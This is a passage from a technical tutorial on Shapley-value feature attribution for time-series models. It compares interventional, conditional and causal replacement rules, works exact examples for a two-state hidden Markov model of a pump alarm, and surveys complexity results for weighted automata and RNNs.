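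The baseline and interventional rules put sudden jumps into an autocorrelated series, where neighbouring values tend to be similar. The conditional rule keeps the series realistic, but removing a single reading then changes little, because the neighbouring readings nearly determine its value.

If a method removes the fourth and fifth readings together, the interventional rule can take both replacements from the same past record, so they fit each other but not the readings around them. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) points out that the rule keeps the dependencies among the removed inputs. Some methods draw each removed input separately and lose those dependencies too. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) show in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that drawing inputs separately changes the result. If two bits are always equal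 and each value is equally likely, their product averages 0.5 when a method draws the bits together and 0.25 when it draws them separately.

### A series of two readings

Suppose a series has two readings, $X_1$ and $X_2=0.8X_1+\varepsilon$, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The noise $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian and independent of $X_1$. The model returns the second reading, $F(x)=x_2$, and the input is $(1,1)$.

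With no readings known, the average output is 0 under both the interventional and the conditional rule. Once the method keeps $x_2$, the output is 1. The rules differ only when the method keeps $x_1$ alone. The interventional rule then draws the second reading without regard to the first and gets an average of 0, while the conditional rule gets 0.8. With two inputs, a Shapley value is the average of what an input adds when it arrives first and what it adds when it arrives last:

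$$\begin{aligned}
\text{interventional:}\quad & \phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[(0-0)+(1-1)\bigr]=0, & \phi_2&=\tfrac12\bigl[(1-0)+(1-0)\bigr]=1\\
\text{conditional:}\quad & \phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.8-0)+(1-1)\bigr]=0.4, & \phi_2&=\tfrac12\bigl[(1-0)+(1-0.8)\bigr]=0.6
\end{aligned}$$

A baseline of $(0,0)$ gives the same scores as the interventional rule, because the model is linear and the baseline equals the mean.

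The interventional scores match the function, since changing $x_1$ never changes the output. But to compute them, the method runs the model on pairs that hardly ever occur. When the first reading is 1, it draws a second reading below −1 about one time in six, while in real series this happens about once in 740 cases. Such pairs cause no problem for $F(x)=x_2$, but a recurrent network has had almost no training on them, so its output could be arbitrary. The conditional rule draws these pairs only as often as they really occur, but it gives $x_1$ a score of 0.4 even though $x_1$ doesn't affect the output.

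### Whether an unused input may get credit

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend interventional values with a causal argument. They treat the model as a program whose inputs cause its output, and they distinguish the pump's actual temperature from the number fed into the program. In a real pump, a hot third hour makes a hot fourth hour likely, but changing the third number in the program does not change the fourth. To find out what the third number contributes, one should therefore set it and let the other numbers vary as they usually do, which is the interventional rule. The argument does not require knowing what causes what inside the pump.

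Sundararajan and Najmi reach a similar conclusion using a condition they call Dummy, which requires an input that the model never refers to to score zero. Conditional values violate it. In a linear model of diabetes progression, seven of the ten inputs had no influence on the output, yet conditional values gave them nonzero scores.

On the other side, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue that two models should get the same explanation if they give the same outputs on all realistic data. Otherwise a developer can change the explanation without changing the behaviour. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for responding to the entry for sex. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of the data, but its interventional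 score for sex fell to zero. The two networks' conditional scores remained similar.

Frye and colleagues regard the zero as concealment, because the network still treats men and women almost exactly as before. The Dummy condition requires a score of zero for any entry that the network no longer uses, so a zero interventional score doesn't rule out discrimination through related variables. Sundararajan and Najmi give the opposite warning about fairness, that a nonzero conditional score could make people believe that a model is sensitive to a variable it doesn't use.

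In an example from Janzing and colleagues, two bits are always equal, each value is equally likely, and the model returns $x_1$. At $(1,1)$, the interventional scores are 0.5 and 0, and the conditional scores are 0.25 and 0.25. A second model that returns $x_2$ gives the same outputs on real data. If unused inputs must score zero and models that agree on the data must get equal scores, both bits must score zero in both models. But the scores must also add up to 0.5, the difference between the output and its average. No method can meet all three requirements, so a user has to choose which one to give up.

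Experiments often assume either the interventional or the conditional rule when they define the correct score. Janzing and colleagues tested both rules on linear models, taking the correct score to be the coefficient times the input's distance from its mean, $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, which is exactly the interventional value of a linear model. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, simulated correlated data and measured each method's distance from the true Shapley values, which they defined with the conditional rule. KernelSHAP did well on independent inputs but was less accurate than their conditional methods on correlated ones. Both results show how accurately a method computes a chosen quantity, not whether that quantity is the right one.

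Frye and colleagues also ran a test that depends less on the definition. They generated 10,000 data points with 20 values each. In 99% of the points, all 20 values were noisy copies of one hidden bit. In the remaining 1%, the outliers, the first five values were copies of the opposite bit. A detector identified every outlier, and they counted an explanation as correct if it gave those five values the five highest scores. Interventional explanations were wrong in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and in two thirds at the highest. Conditional explanations were wrong far less often.

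The interventional rule failed because it created outliers. If it keeps some values from a normal point and fills in the rest from another point with the opposite bit, the result breaks the usual pattern, and the detector correctly flags it. A pump alarm would have the same problem if it went off because a replacement value of 40 °C was placed between readings of 55 and 57 °C. The conditional rule had the advantage that the researchers knew the exact distribution of the data, which is seldom the case in practice.

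Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose. For applicants who want to know how to get a loan, they favour interventional values. They trained a logistic regression on loan records, ranked each applicant's inputs by each type of value, and replaced up to ten inputs with their means, one at a time. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted log-odds of default much more than following the other ranking. This was bound to happen because, in a linear model, setting an input to its mean lowers the output by exactly that input's interventional value.

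Their second case is a search for genes that affect how a cancer responds to a drug. They used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients but simulated the response from 40 of 1,000 genes. Then they fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick a few inputs from each correlated group. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values did, because they also credited genes the lasso had left out. However, interventional values did about as well after the researchers switched to an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated inputs. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. Someone who mainly wants to learn about the data may therefore do better to change the model than the replacement rule.

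### Estimating the conditional distribution

The conditional rule requires the distribution of the removed readings given the ones kept, which is usually unknown. The simplest estimate uses only past records that match the kept readings exactly. Sundararajan and Najmi show what happens when the readings are continuous and no other record shares any of them. Whichever reading the method adds first identifies the whole record, so that reading gets all the credit in that ordering. Averaging over all orderings then gives every reading the same score, regardless of the model. Accepting records that are close to the kept readings avoids this, but the scores then depend on how close a record must be to count as a match.

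Aas and colleagues tried several other estimates. If the inputs are jointly Gaussian with mean $m$ and covariance matrix $C$, the average of the removed inputs, given the kept ones, is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[Z_{\bar S}\mid Z_S=x_S\bigr]=m_{\bar S}+C_{\bar S S}\,C_{SS}^{-1}\,(x_S-m_S)$$

For the series of two readings, this gives the 0.8 used above. When the data are far from Gaussian, the method can instead weight past records by how closely they match the kept inputs. This worked very well when only a few inputs were kept, but the Gaussian estimate did better when more were kept, as would usually be the case with a day of hourly readings.

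Frye and colleagues trained one neural network to generate plausible values for the missing inputs, and another to predict the explained model's output directly from an incomplete input. The second was more accurate and needed about a tenth as many runs of the explained model, but it has to be retrained for each model, while the first can serve many. The problem is still open, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tries large pretrained models on it. A poor estimate can reintroduce the unrealistic series that these methods were meant to avoid.

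*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes a compromise that accounts for how probable each altered input is. Under its version of the Dummy condition, an input must score zero if neither the model nor the data distribution depends on it. But the scores now add up to a difference in the product of model output and probability density, which is harder to explain to a pump operator than a difference in output alone.

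### Using the direction of time

None of the three rules uses the fact that earlier readings can influence later ones but not the reverse. Suppose the model returns the first of the two readings, $F(x)=x_1$. The conditional rule gives the second reading a score of 0.4, because a high second reading suggests the first was high too.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses knowledge of real-world causes to prevent this. When it sets the first reading, the second responds as it would in the real process. When it sets the second, the first stays as it was. The paper also describes asymmetric Shapley values, which average only over orderings in which causes come before their effects. For a series, this can mean adding the readings in order of time. At $(1,1)$, the rules give these scores for the first and second reading:

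| Rule | Model returns $x_2$ | Model returns $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline $(0,0)$ | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Interventional | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Conditional | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| Causal | 0.4 and 0.6 | 1 and 0 |
| Conditional, in order of time only | 0.8 and 0.2 | 1 and 0 |

The first reading scores 0.8 because it leads one to expect a second reading of 0.8, and the second scores 0.2 because it exceeds that expectation by 0.2. The scores are the same if the model instead receives $x_1$ and the surprise $x_2-0.8x_1$. These inputs are independent, so the interventional and conditional rules agree. Chen and colleagues suggest looking for such independent inputs to resolve the dispute. However, the user must first know how one reading depends on the last, and the scores then describe surprises rather than readings.

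### A test of eleven methods on two-step series

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations*, from July 2026, applies the dispute to forecasting models. It starts from a graph that links an input to a forecast if the forecast still depends on that input once all the other inputs are known. A good explanation, in the paper's terms, should recover this graph, and to do so it must meet two conditions:

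- *On-manifold evaluation.* Models that agree on all data that can occur must get identical scores.
- *Conditional separation.* An input must score zero if, given the other inputs, the model's output doesn't depend on it.

The paper uses a series of two readings and three linear models. For the first two models, $X_2=\delta X_1+\varepsilon$, as in the example above. For the third, there is no noise, so $X_2=\delta X_1$ exactly:

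$$f_1=\beta x_2,\qquad f_2=\beta x_2+\gamma x_1,\qquad f_3=\beta x_2+\gamma(x_2-\delta x_1)$$

The bracket in $f_3$ is always zero on real data, so $f_3$ and $f_1$ then give the same outputs. The paper therefore requires a score of zero for the first reading under $f_1$ and $f_3$, and a positive score under $f_2$. It reports the following scores for that reading:

| Type | Method | $f_1$ (should be 0) | $f_2$ (should be positive) | $f_3$ (should be 0) |
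|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP and LIME variants | KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| | TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| | ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| | TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Gradient methods | Plain gradient | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| | Temporal integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Methods with time-aware replacement | WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
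| | Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| | FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The paper concludes that SHAP and gradient methods fail and that FIT, WinIT and Dynamask, which replace removed observations with more realistic values, are the most promising starting point, but its results support only a narrower conclusion.

According to the paper's Theorem 1, SHAP can falsely link an input to a forecast. The proof uses a chain like the one for $f_1$, where it claims that both the marginal (or interventional) and the conditional variant give the first reading a nonzero score. That is true of conditional values, as the score of 0.4 in the earlier example shows. But KernelSHAP, which typically computes interventional values, gave the first reading a score of 0.00 on $f_1$, and the formula $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$ gives exactly zero for an input with no coefficient.

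The error comes from the quantity that the paper analyses in its appendix, the change in the average output when only one input is known:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[F(X)\mid X_1]-\mathbb{E}[F(X)]\,\bigr|\Bigr]$$

This expression lets the second reading depend on the first, as the conditional rule does. KernelSHAP draws the second reading independently of the first, so the proof doesn't apply to it. The table shows that KernelSHAP, TimeSHAP and all four gradient methods distinguished $f_1$ from $f_2$, so autocorrelation alone did not make them fail.

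These six methods failed only on $f_3$, and whether that is a failure depends on the dispute over unused inputs. Frye and colleagues require equal scores under $f_1$ and $f_3$. Janzing and colleagues would consider the nonzero score correct, because $f_3$ equals $(\beta+\gamma)x_2-\gamma\delta x_1$, so changing $x_1$ alone changes its output. This could matter in practice, because an error in the sensor's first reading would change the forecast from $f_3$ but not the one from $f_1$.

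The paper's two conditions also cause a problem when combined. When $X_2=\delta X_1$ exactly, each reading determines the other. Conditional separation, read literally, then requires a score of zero for both readings, even though the forecast varies with them. Conditional Shapley values would treat $f_1$ and $f_3$ alike on these data, as on-manifold evaluation requires, but they would split the credit equally between the readings and so violate conditional separation.

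FIT and WinIT both gave the first reading a score of zero under $f_2$, even though the model uses it. A method that always returned zero would have produced the same rows in the table, so their correct zeros under $f_1$ and $f_3$ are weak evidence that they can separate used from unused inputs. Dynamask is the only method that the paper marks as correct on all three models, and its score under $f_2$ was only 0.01. The same score counts as an error for TS-MULE under $f_1$. With a slightly higher threshold, Dynamask would fail on $f_2$ and TS-MULE would pass on $f_1$.

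As a remedy, the paper proposes a table of scores for every combination of input variable, forecast variable and time step. It acknowledges that the table is only a format for the scores, and that how to compute scores that meet both conditions remains the central open problem. The table can show which forecast an input affects, but it doesn't specify how to replace a removed reading.

### Correlated inputs in a larger simulation

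In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog Bank Underground, Cickovic and Serafino measured how correlated inputs affect popular explanation methods. They generated two datasets with 50,000 rows and 50 inputs each, one with independent inputs and one with correlated inputs, where the median absolute correlation between pairs was only about 0.20. In both, the target was a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network, and ranked the inputs with four methods, including SHAP and LIME.

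They then compared each ranking with the ranking by the weights that generated the data, using a coefficient that is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Over 500 runs, the coefficient was close to 1 for independent inputs. For correlated inputs, the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs the coefficient was negative. In many runs, inputs among the three most important dropped far down the list or out of the top ten.

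This is a large fall for such mild correlation, but it doesn't measure faithfulness directly. A model trained on correlated inputs can predict well while using different inputs from those that generated the target. An explanation that correctly identifies the inputs the model uses would then score badly. Comparing the rankings with what each fitted model computes would separate errors in the explanation from differences between the model and the data.

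*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that SHAP and LIME often misstate effects in the data, even when the inputs are independent and the model predicts well. This is partly because SHAP, by definition, gives an input with a positive effect a negative score whenever its value is below average. In 42% of 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME, researchers mistook the scores for facts about the data.

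The Bank Underground simulation also uses tabular data, with no order among the rows or inputs. Neighbouring sensor readings often have correlations far above 0.20, which is a reason to expect worse rankings for an RNN or a hidden Markov model, but the simulation can't show how much worse. It also didn't compare replacement rules. Cickovic and Serafino mention conditional SHAP only as an alternative that needs a lot of computation and is fragile with many inputs.

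### Matching the rule to the question

A fixed baseline suits a question that contains a comparison, such as why the predicted probability of a blockage is higher today than it was yesterday at the same hour. Yesterday's readings are the natural baseline for that question. The method needs only one model run per group and no estimate of the data distribution. Sundararajan and Najmi add that a baseline can hold some inputs constant on purpose. For someone refused a loan, a baseline that keeps the applicant's own age gives age a score of zero and leaves the credit to things the applicant can change. If no comparison stands out, the scores may reflect the choice of baseline more than the model.

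Interventional values are the better choice for an engineer who wants to know whether the model uses a sensor at all, or what would happen if that sensor gave a wrong value. Unrealistic series are relevant to these questions because a broken sensor produces them. Checking the model's outputs on the altered series is still worthwhile if the model is nonlinear. If a pump model reports a blockage for most of them, the average output no longer represents a normal pump, and the scores will have the same fault as in the outlier test.

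Conditional values measure how much each reading revealed about the model's output. They suit alarms and other detectors that react to broken patterns, if the estimate of the data distribution is good. They can't show that a model ignores a reading. In the journal version of their paper, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2021) report the view that neither rule is better in general, and soften an earlier warning that KernelSHAP could be completely wrong.

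Computing both kinds of value can be more informative than choosing between them. In the two-reading example, the first reading scores 0 under the interventional rule and 0.4 under the conditional rule. These scores show that the model doesn't use the reading, but that the reading helps to predict the model's output. For a recurrent network, the conditional score requires a separate model of the data. A hidden Markov model already assigns a probability to every possible series, so it can supply the conditional distribution, as long as it describes the real process well.

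## Working out exact scores for a hidden Markov model

A two-state HMM is small enough to explain by hand. Suppose the pump has a simpler sensor that either raises an alarm or stays silent each hour. The pump has two hidden states, fault and normal, which are equally likely at the start. It stays in the same state from one hour to the next with probability 0.9. The sensor raises an alarm with probability 0.8 during a fault and 0.2 during normal operation. We want to explain the filtered probability that the pump has a fault now.

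### Two alarms

Suppose the sensor raises an alarm in each of the first two hours. The first alarm moves the fault probability from 0.5 to 0.8. The predict move then allows for a change of state, which gives $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=0.74$, and the second alarm updates this to

$$\frac{0.74\times0.8}{0.74\times0.8+0.26\times0.2}=\frac{0.592}{0.644}=0.919$$

The Shapley values also depend on the filter's output for other series. This output is 0.416 for an alarm followed by silence, 0.584 for silence followed by an alarm, and 0.081 for two silences. With no readings known, the average output is 0.5.

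Under the interventional rule, the replacement for a removed reading is an alarm half of the time, because alarms and silences are equally common overall. Keeping only the first alarm gives an average of $(0.919+0.416)/2=0.667$, and keeping only the second gives $(0.919+0.584)/2=0.752$. The scores are

$$\begin{aligned}\phi_1&=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.667-0.5)+(0.919-0.752)\bigr]=0.167\\ \phi_2&=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.752-0.5)+(0.919-0.667)\bigr]=0.252\end{aligned}$$

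Under the conditional rule, an alarm follows an alarm with probability 0.644, so keeping only the first alarm gives $0.644\times0.919+0.356\times0.416=0.74$. Keeping only the second gives 0.8. The scores become

$$\begin{aligned}\phi_1&=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.74-0.5)+(0.919-0.8)\bigr]=0.180\\ \phi_2&=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.8-0.5)+(0.919-0.74)\bigr]=0.240\end{aligned}$$

Both pairs of scores add up to 0.419, the difference between the output and its average. The second alarm scores higher in both pairs because the pump may have changed state since the first. The first alarm's score is slightly higher under the conditional rule because that alarm also makes the second more likely.

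### Skipping the update for a missing observation

An HMM can run on a series with gaps, so it doesn't need a rule for filling them in. When an observation is missing, the filter runs the prediction step and skips the update. If the second reading is missing after a first alarm, the fault probability is the predicted value, 0.74.

This is the same number as the conditional value, and the two always agree if the data follow the HMM itself. Write $X_t$ for the hidden state at time $t$, $Y_1,\dots,Y_t$ for the observations and $S$ for the ones that the method keeps. Then

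$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[P(X_t=i\mid Y_1,\dots,Y_t)\,\big|\,Y_S=y_S\bigr]=P(X_t=i\mid Y_S=y_S)$$

The left side is the conditional value, which is the filter's output averaged over the missing observations. The right side is what the filter computes when it skips the updates for those observations. They are equal because averaging a probability over all the possible observations gives the probability before observing them.

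The equality fails if the real data differ from the HMM. Suppose that, in the real pump, an alarm follows an alarm 90% of the time instead of 64.4%. The filter's estimate without the second reading is still 0.74, but its average output after that reading, over real data, is now $0.9\times0.919+0.1\times0.416=0.869$.

Skipping the update also fails for outputs other than a state probability. The log-odds of a fault are 2.43 after two alarms and −0.34 after an alarm and a silence, so their expected value given the first alarm is 1.45. Skipping the update instead gives a fault probability of 0.74, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.05. Anyone who explains log-odds therefore has to average them explicitly.

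### Five alarms and one-at-a-time removal

After five alarms in a row, the fault probability is 0.964, which is 0.464 above its starting value. The table shows what happens to this probability when the filter skips the update for only one alarm, and when it uses only one alarm. The last column gives the conditional Shapley values, which average over all 32 groups of alarms. The sums use unrounded values.

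| Alarm | Drop when only this alarm is missing | Rise when only this alarm is known | Conditional Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.002 | 0.123 | 0.044 |
| Second | 0.003 | 0.154 | 0.057 |
| Third | 0.008 | 0.192 | 0.077 |
| Fourth | 0.026 | 0.240 | 0.111 |
| Fifth | 0.094 | 0.300 | 0.175 |
| Sum | 0.134 | 1.008 | 0.464 |

Removing one alarm at a time accounts for only 29% of the total rise. The first three alarms bring the probability to 0.953 on their own, but this method could make them seem unimportant. Adding one alarm at a time overstates their effect, because the separate rises add up to more than twice the total. Both errors occur because each alarm mostly repeats information from the others. The Shapley values add up to the total, but they don't show this redundancy. Comparing the first two columns does, because an alarm with a large effect alone but a small effect when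 removed can be replaced by the others.

Some of the redundancy comes from the probability scale. The five drops add up to 71% of the total in log-odds, compared with 29% in probabilities. If the pump could never change state, they would add up to 100% of the total in log-odds but only 3% in probabilities.

Replacing the alarm in the fifth reading with silence lowers the fault probability to 0.625, a drop of 0.339, whereas removing the reading lowers it by 0.094. The drop is larger because silence is evidence that the pump is normal, so a fixed baseline of silence compares an alarm with the opposite evidence.

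A sixth alarm would add only 0.0005 to the filtered probability. Lathouwers and Bechhoefer (2018) explain in *When memory pays* that repeating the same observation can't raise the filtered probability of a state above a maximum confidence level, because the state may have changed during the last step. In this HMM the maximum is 0.9645.

They also calculate when past observations can change the filter's best guess, the state with the highest probability. For a symmetric two-state HMM that changes state with probability $a\le\tfrac14$ and has a sensor error rate of $b$, the threshold is

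$$b_c=\tfrac12\bigl(1-\sqrt{1-4a}\bigr)$$

If the error rate is below $b_c$, the best guess always matches the latest reading, so earlier readings never affect it. For the pump, $a=0.1$ gives $b_c = 0.113$, and the sensor's error rate of 0.2 is above that. After two alarms and a silence, the fault probability is still 0.559, so the best guess is "fault" despite the latest reading. After one alarm and a silence, it is 0.416, so the extra alarm changes the best guess.

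### Past states and the most likely path

Smoothing is the name for estimating a past state with the help of later readings. In the equations of Sidrow and colleagues, a forward pass through the series gives $\alpha_t(i)$, the probability of the observations up to time $t$ together with state $i$ at that time. The backward pass gives $\beta_t(i)$, the probability of the later observations if the state at time $t$ is $i$. The smoothed probability is

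$$\gamma_t(i)=\frac{\alpha_t(i)\,\beta_t(i)}{\sum_j\alpha_t(j)\,\beta_t(j)}$$

For the first of two alarms, $\alpha_1=(0.4,\,0.1)$ and $\beta_1=(0.74,\,0.26)$ for fault and normal, so the probability of a fault in the first hour is $0.296/0.322=0.919$. This equals the filtered probability in the second hour, but the scores are swapped. The first alarm now has a conditional value of 0.240 and the second 0.180, because the first is a direct reading of the first hour's state.

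Smoothing also adds redundancy, since a past state has neighbours on both sides. With five alarms, the probability of a fault in the third hour is 0.990. Skipping one alarm at a time, from first to last, lowers it by 0.007, 0.012, 0.028, 0.012 and 0.007. These drops sum to only 0.066, although the five alarms together raise the probability by 0.490. A missing observation still has the same meaning as in filtering, because both passes can skip its update.

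The Viterbi algorithm returns a path of states instead of a number, so an attribution method first needs a numerical output to explain. A natural choice is the difference in log-probability between the best path $q$ and a chosen alternative $r$. With $e_j(y)$ for the emission probabilities, as before, this is

$$\log\frac{P(q,y)}{P(r,y)}=c(q,r)+\sum_t\log\frac{e_{q_t}(y_t)}{e_{r_t}(y_t)}$$

where $c(q,r)$ collects the initial and transition probabilities and doesn't depend on the observations. The difference is exactly additive, so each observation gets one score and no interactions are missing. For two alarms, comparing "fault, fault" with "normal, normal" gives each alarm a score of $\log 4$, or 1.39. The later alarm no longer counts for more, because both alarms distinguish equally well between these two paths.

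This works only while the two paths stay fixed. Suppose three alarms are followed by two silences. Compared with staying in the fault state, switching to normal after the alarms divides the path's probability by 9, because a change of state has probability 0.1 instead of 0.9. Each silence then multiplies it by 4. Two silences give a factor of 16, which is more than 9, so the best path includes the switch. Removing either silence leaves a factor of only 4, and the best path stays in the fault state throughout, so each silence seems decisive. With three silences, removing any one still leaves a factor of 16 and the best path still ends in normal, so no single silence seems to matter.

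### Writing the model as a product of matrices

A long series has too many groups of readings to list, but for some models and replacement rules, we can sum over all the groups without listing them. The method starts by writing the HMM in a different form.

For each possible observation, multiply every transition probability by the probability of that observation in the new state. The pump then has one matrix for an alarm and one for silence, with fault in the first row and column and normal in the second:

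$$M_{\text{alarm}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.72&0.02\\0.08&0.18\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_{\text{silence}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.18&0.08\\0.02&0.72\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the vector $(0.5,\,0.5)$ by $M_{\text{alarm}}$ twice gives $(0.296,\,0.026)$. The first entry is the probability that both alarms occur and the pump is faulty in the second hour, and the second entry is the corresponding probability for a normal pump. Their sum, 0.322, is the likelihood, the probability that the HMM produces these observations. The two matrices add up to the plain transition matrix, so using their sum for a missing observation is the same as skipping the update.

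A weighted automaton is any function of a sequence $w=w_1\dots w_n$ that has this form:

$$f(w)=\alpha^\top A_{w_1}A_{w_2}\cdots A_{w_n}\,\beta$$

A weighted automaton has one matrix for each symbol, a starting vector $\alpha$ and a final vector $\beta$, and the entries can be any real numbers. The pump's matrices give the likelihood when the final vector is $(1,1)$, and the joint probability of the observations and a current fault when it is $(1,0)$. The parity machine is also a weighted automaton, in which a 0 leaves the state vector unchanged and a 1 swaps its two entries.

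The matrix form makes some very large sums easy. Adding up $f$ over every sequence of length $n$ gives

$$\sum_{w}\alpha^\top A_{w_1}\cdots A_{w_n}\,\beta=\alpha^\top\Bigl(\sum_\sigma A_\sigma\Bigr)^{n}\beta$$

where $\sigma$ runs over the symbols. With two symbols, the left side has $2^n$ terms, while the right side needs about $n$ matrix multiplications.

### Exact scores in polynomial time

Marzouk and de la Higuera (2024), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions*, proved that conditional Shapley values for weighted automata can be computed in polynomial time if the data form a Markov chain, in which the next symbol depends only on the current one and there is no hidden state. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

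They first write each group of kept entries as a pattern. For the series *abbaa*, keeping the second and fourth symbols gives the pattern *#b#a#*, where # stands for any symbol. The score of an entry then becomes a weighted sum, over group sizes, of the difference between two averages. One average is over patterns of that size, and the other is over the same patterns with the entry in question turned into #. To compute such an average, one has to sum the following product over all patterns $p$ and all sequences $w'$ that fit them:

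$$(\text{weight of }p)\times f(w')\times P(w')\times\frac{1}{P(p)}$$

Here $P(w')$ is the probability of the sequence and $P(p)$ is the total probability of all sequences that fit the pattern. If each of the four factors is a weighted automaton, or a version that reads the pattern and the sequence together, then so is their product, whose state combines the states of all four. The sum over patterns and sequences then reduces to a series of matrix multiplications, as in the formula above.

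The first three factors are fairly easy to build. The weight, for example, depends only on how many symbols the pattern hides, which an automaton can count as it reads. The last factor is harder because dividing one weighted automaton by another does not generally give a weighted automaton. Markov data avoid this problem because, once a symbol is known, the symbols after it do not depend on those before it. $P(p)$ is therefore a product with one term for each gap between kept symbols. Its reciprocal is the product of the terms' reciprocals, which an automaton can compute while tracking only where the last kept symbol was. Marzouk and de la Higuera add that the method extends to data in which each symbol depends on a small number of preceding symbols.

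Observations from an HMM don't split in this way. In the pump example, the chance of a further alarm is 0.701 after two alarms but 0.540 after a silence and an alarm, even though the latest reading is an alarm in both cases. A kept observation doesn't reveal the hidden state, so earlier observations still affect the prediction.

The interventional rule avoids the division, because it draws replacements without regard to the entries kept. In their 2025 paper, Marzouk and colleagues use this to prove that interventional values for weighted automata take polynomial time even when the data come from an HMM. The same holds for fixed-baseline values and for the average of an entry's scores over all series of a given length. They reach the opposite result for recurrent networks. The table combines their results with those from 2024:

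| Model | Shapley value | Independent data | Markov data | HMM data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted automaton | Interventional | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Weighted automaton | Conditional | Polynomial | Polynomial | #P-hard |
| RNN classifier with ReLU | Interventional | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| RNN classifier with ReLU | Conditional | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

ReLU is an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A problem is "NP-hard" if a polynomial-time method for solving it would also give polynomial-time methods for thousands of other problems, which most computer scientists think have none. A "#P-hard" problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to one of those problems, which is generally considered even harder.

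Marzouk and colleagues list the same gap between interventional and conditional values for decision trees, linear regression and ensembles of trees that predict a number. For decision trees, earlier work had proved that conditional values are #P-hard to compute when the data follow a naive Bayes model, in which all inputs depend on one unobserved category. Such a model can be written as an HMM whose hidden state never changes, so the problem is at least as hard when the data can follow any HMM.

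The hardness proof for RNNs uses the fact that Shapley values add up to the model's output minus its average output. Suppose a network outputs only 0 or 1, and it outputs 0 for the sequence being explained. If every sequence is equally likely, the scores add up to minus the share of sequences for which the network outputs 1. A fast way to compute the scores would therefore give a fast way to check whether the network outputs 1 for any sequence. Marzouk and colleagues show that this check is NP-hard by building RNNs that encode the known hard problem of deciding whether some string differs in at most $k$ places from each string in a given list.

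This result shows that exact scores for an RNN can be hard to compute even when the inputs are independent, so realistic replacement values are not the only source of difficulty. The proof uses networks built for the purpose, so it doesn't show that every trained RNN is hard to explain exactly. It also concerns only exact scores for a yes-or-no output, so it doesn't rule out good estimates.

The positive results apply only to a finite set of symbols, so an engineer would have to sort the pump's temperatures into bands first. The running time is polynomial but can still grow quickly. For a series of $n$ readings, building the automaton for the group weights alone takes a number of steps proportional to $n^3$.

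### Likelihoods are covered, but state probabilities are not

People usually want to explain the probability of a state, such as the 0.919 after two alarms. This probability is a ratio of two weighted automata, here $0.296/0.322$, and both the numerator and the denominator change with the observations. Such a ratio need not be a weighted automaton, so the polynomial-time theorems cover the numerator and the denominator separately but not the state probability.

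Scoring the parts instead answers a different question. The interventional scores of the two alarms are:

| Output | First alarm | Second alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the observations | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Joint probability of the observations and a current fault | 0.073 | 0.088 |
| Probability of a current fault, given the observations | 0.167 | 0.252 |

The alarms count equally toward the likelihood because it only measures how typical the series is, and the second alarm's advantage is much smaller in the joint probability than in the state probability. Dividing the numerator's scores by the likelihood doesn't help, because each replaced series has a different likelihood. The likelihood is a useful output if the question is why a series looks unusual, but anomaly detectors often use its logarithm, which the theorems don't cover either.

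The hardness results show that no polynomial-time method is likely to compute conditional values for every weighted automaton under every HMM. They leave open the much narrower case of an HMM's own state probability, with data from that same HMM. Each conditional value in this case takes little computation, because it needs only one run of the filter with some updates skipped. The only problem is the number of groups.

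For the pump, we can get around this by ignoring old readings. Each predict move shrinks any difference in log-odds by at least a fifth, so old readings gradually lose their effect. Using only the latest 20 readings and restarting from 0.5 changes the fault probability by less than 0.01. Those 20 readings form about a million groups, and a computer can run a two-state filter on all of them. This gives exact conditional values for a close approximation of the original output. Lathouwers and Bechhoefer say more generally that a filter's memory only needs to be somewhat longer than its slowest time scale.

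The window grows as states become more persistent. If the pump stayed in the same state with probability 0.99, old differences would shrink by as little as 2% per step, and the same precision would take more than 200 readings. The practical choice is then to sample random orderings of the readings and average what each reading adds. This is easier for an HMM than for most models, because the user doesn't have to sample replacement values as well.

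### Linear recurrent networks

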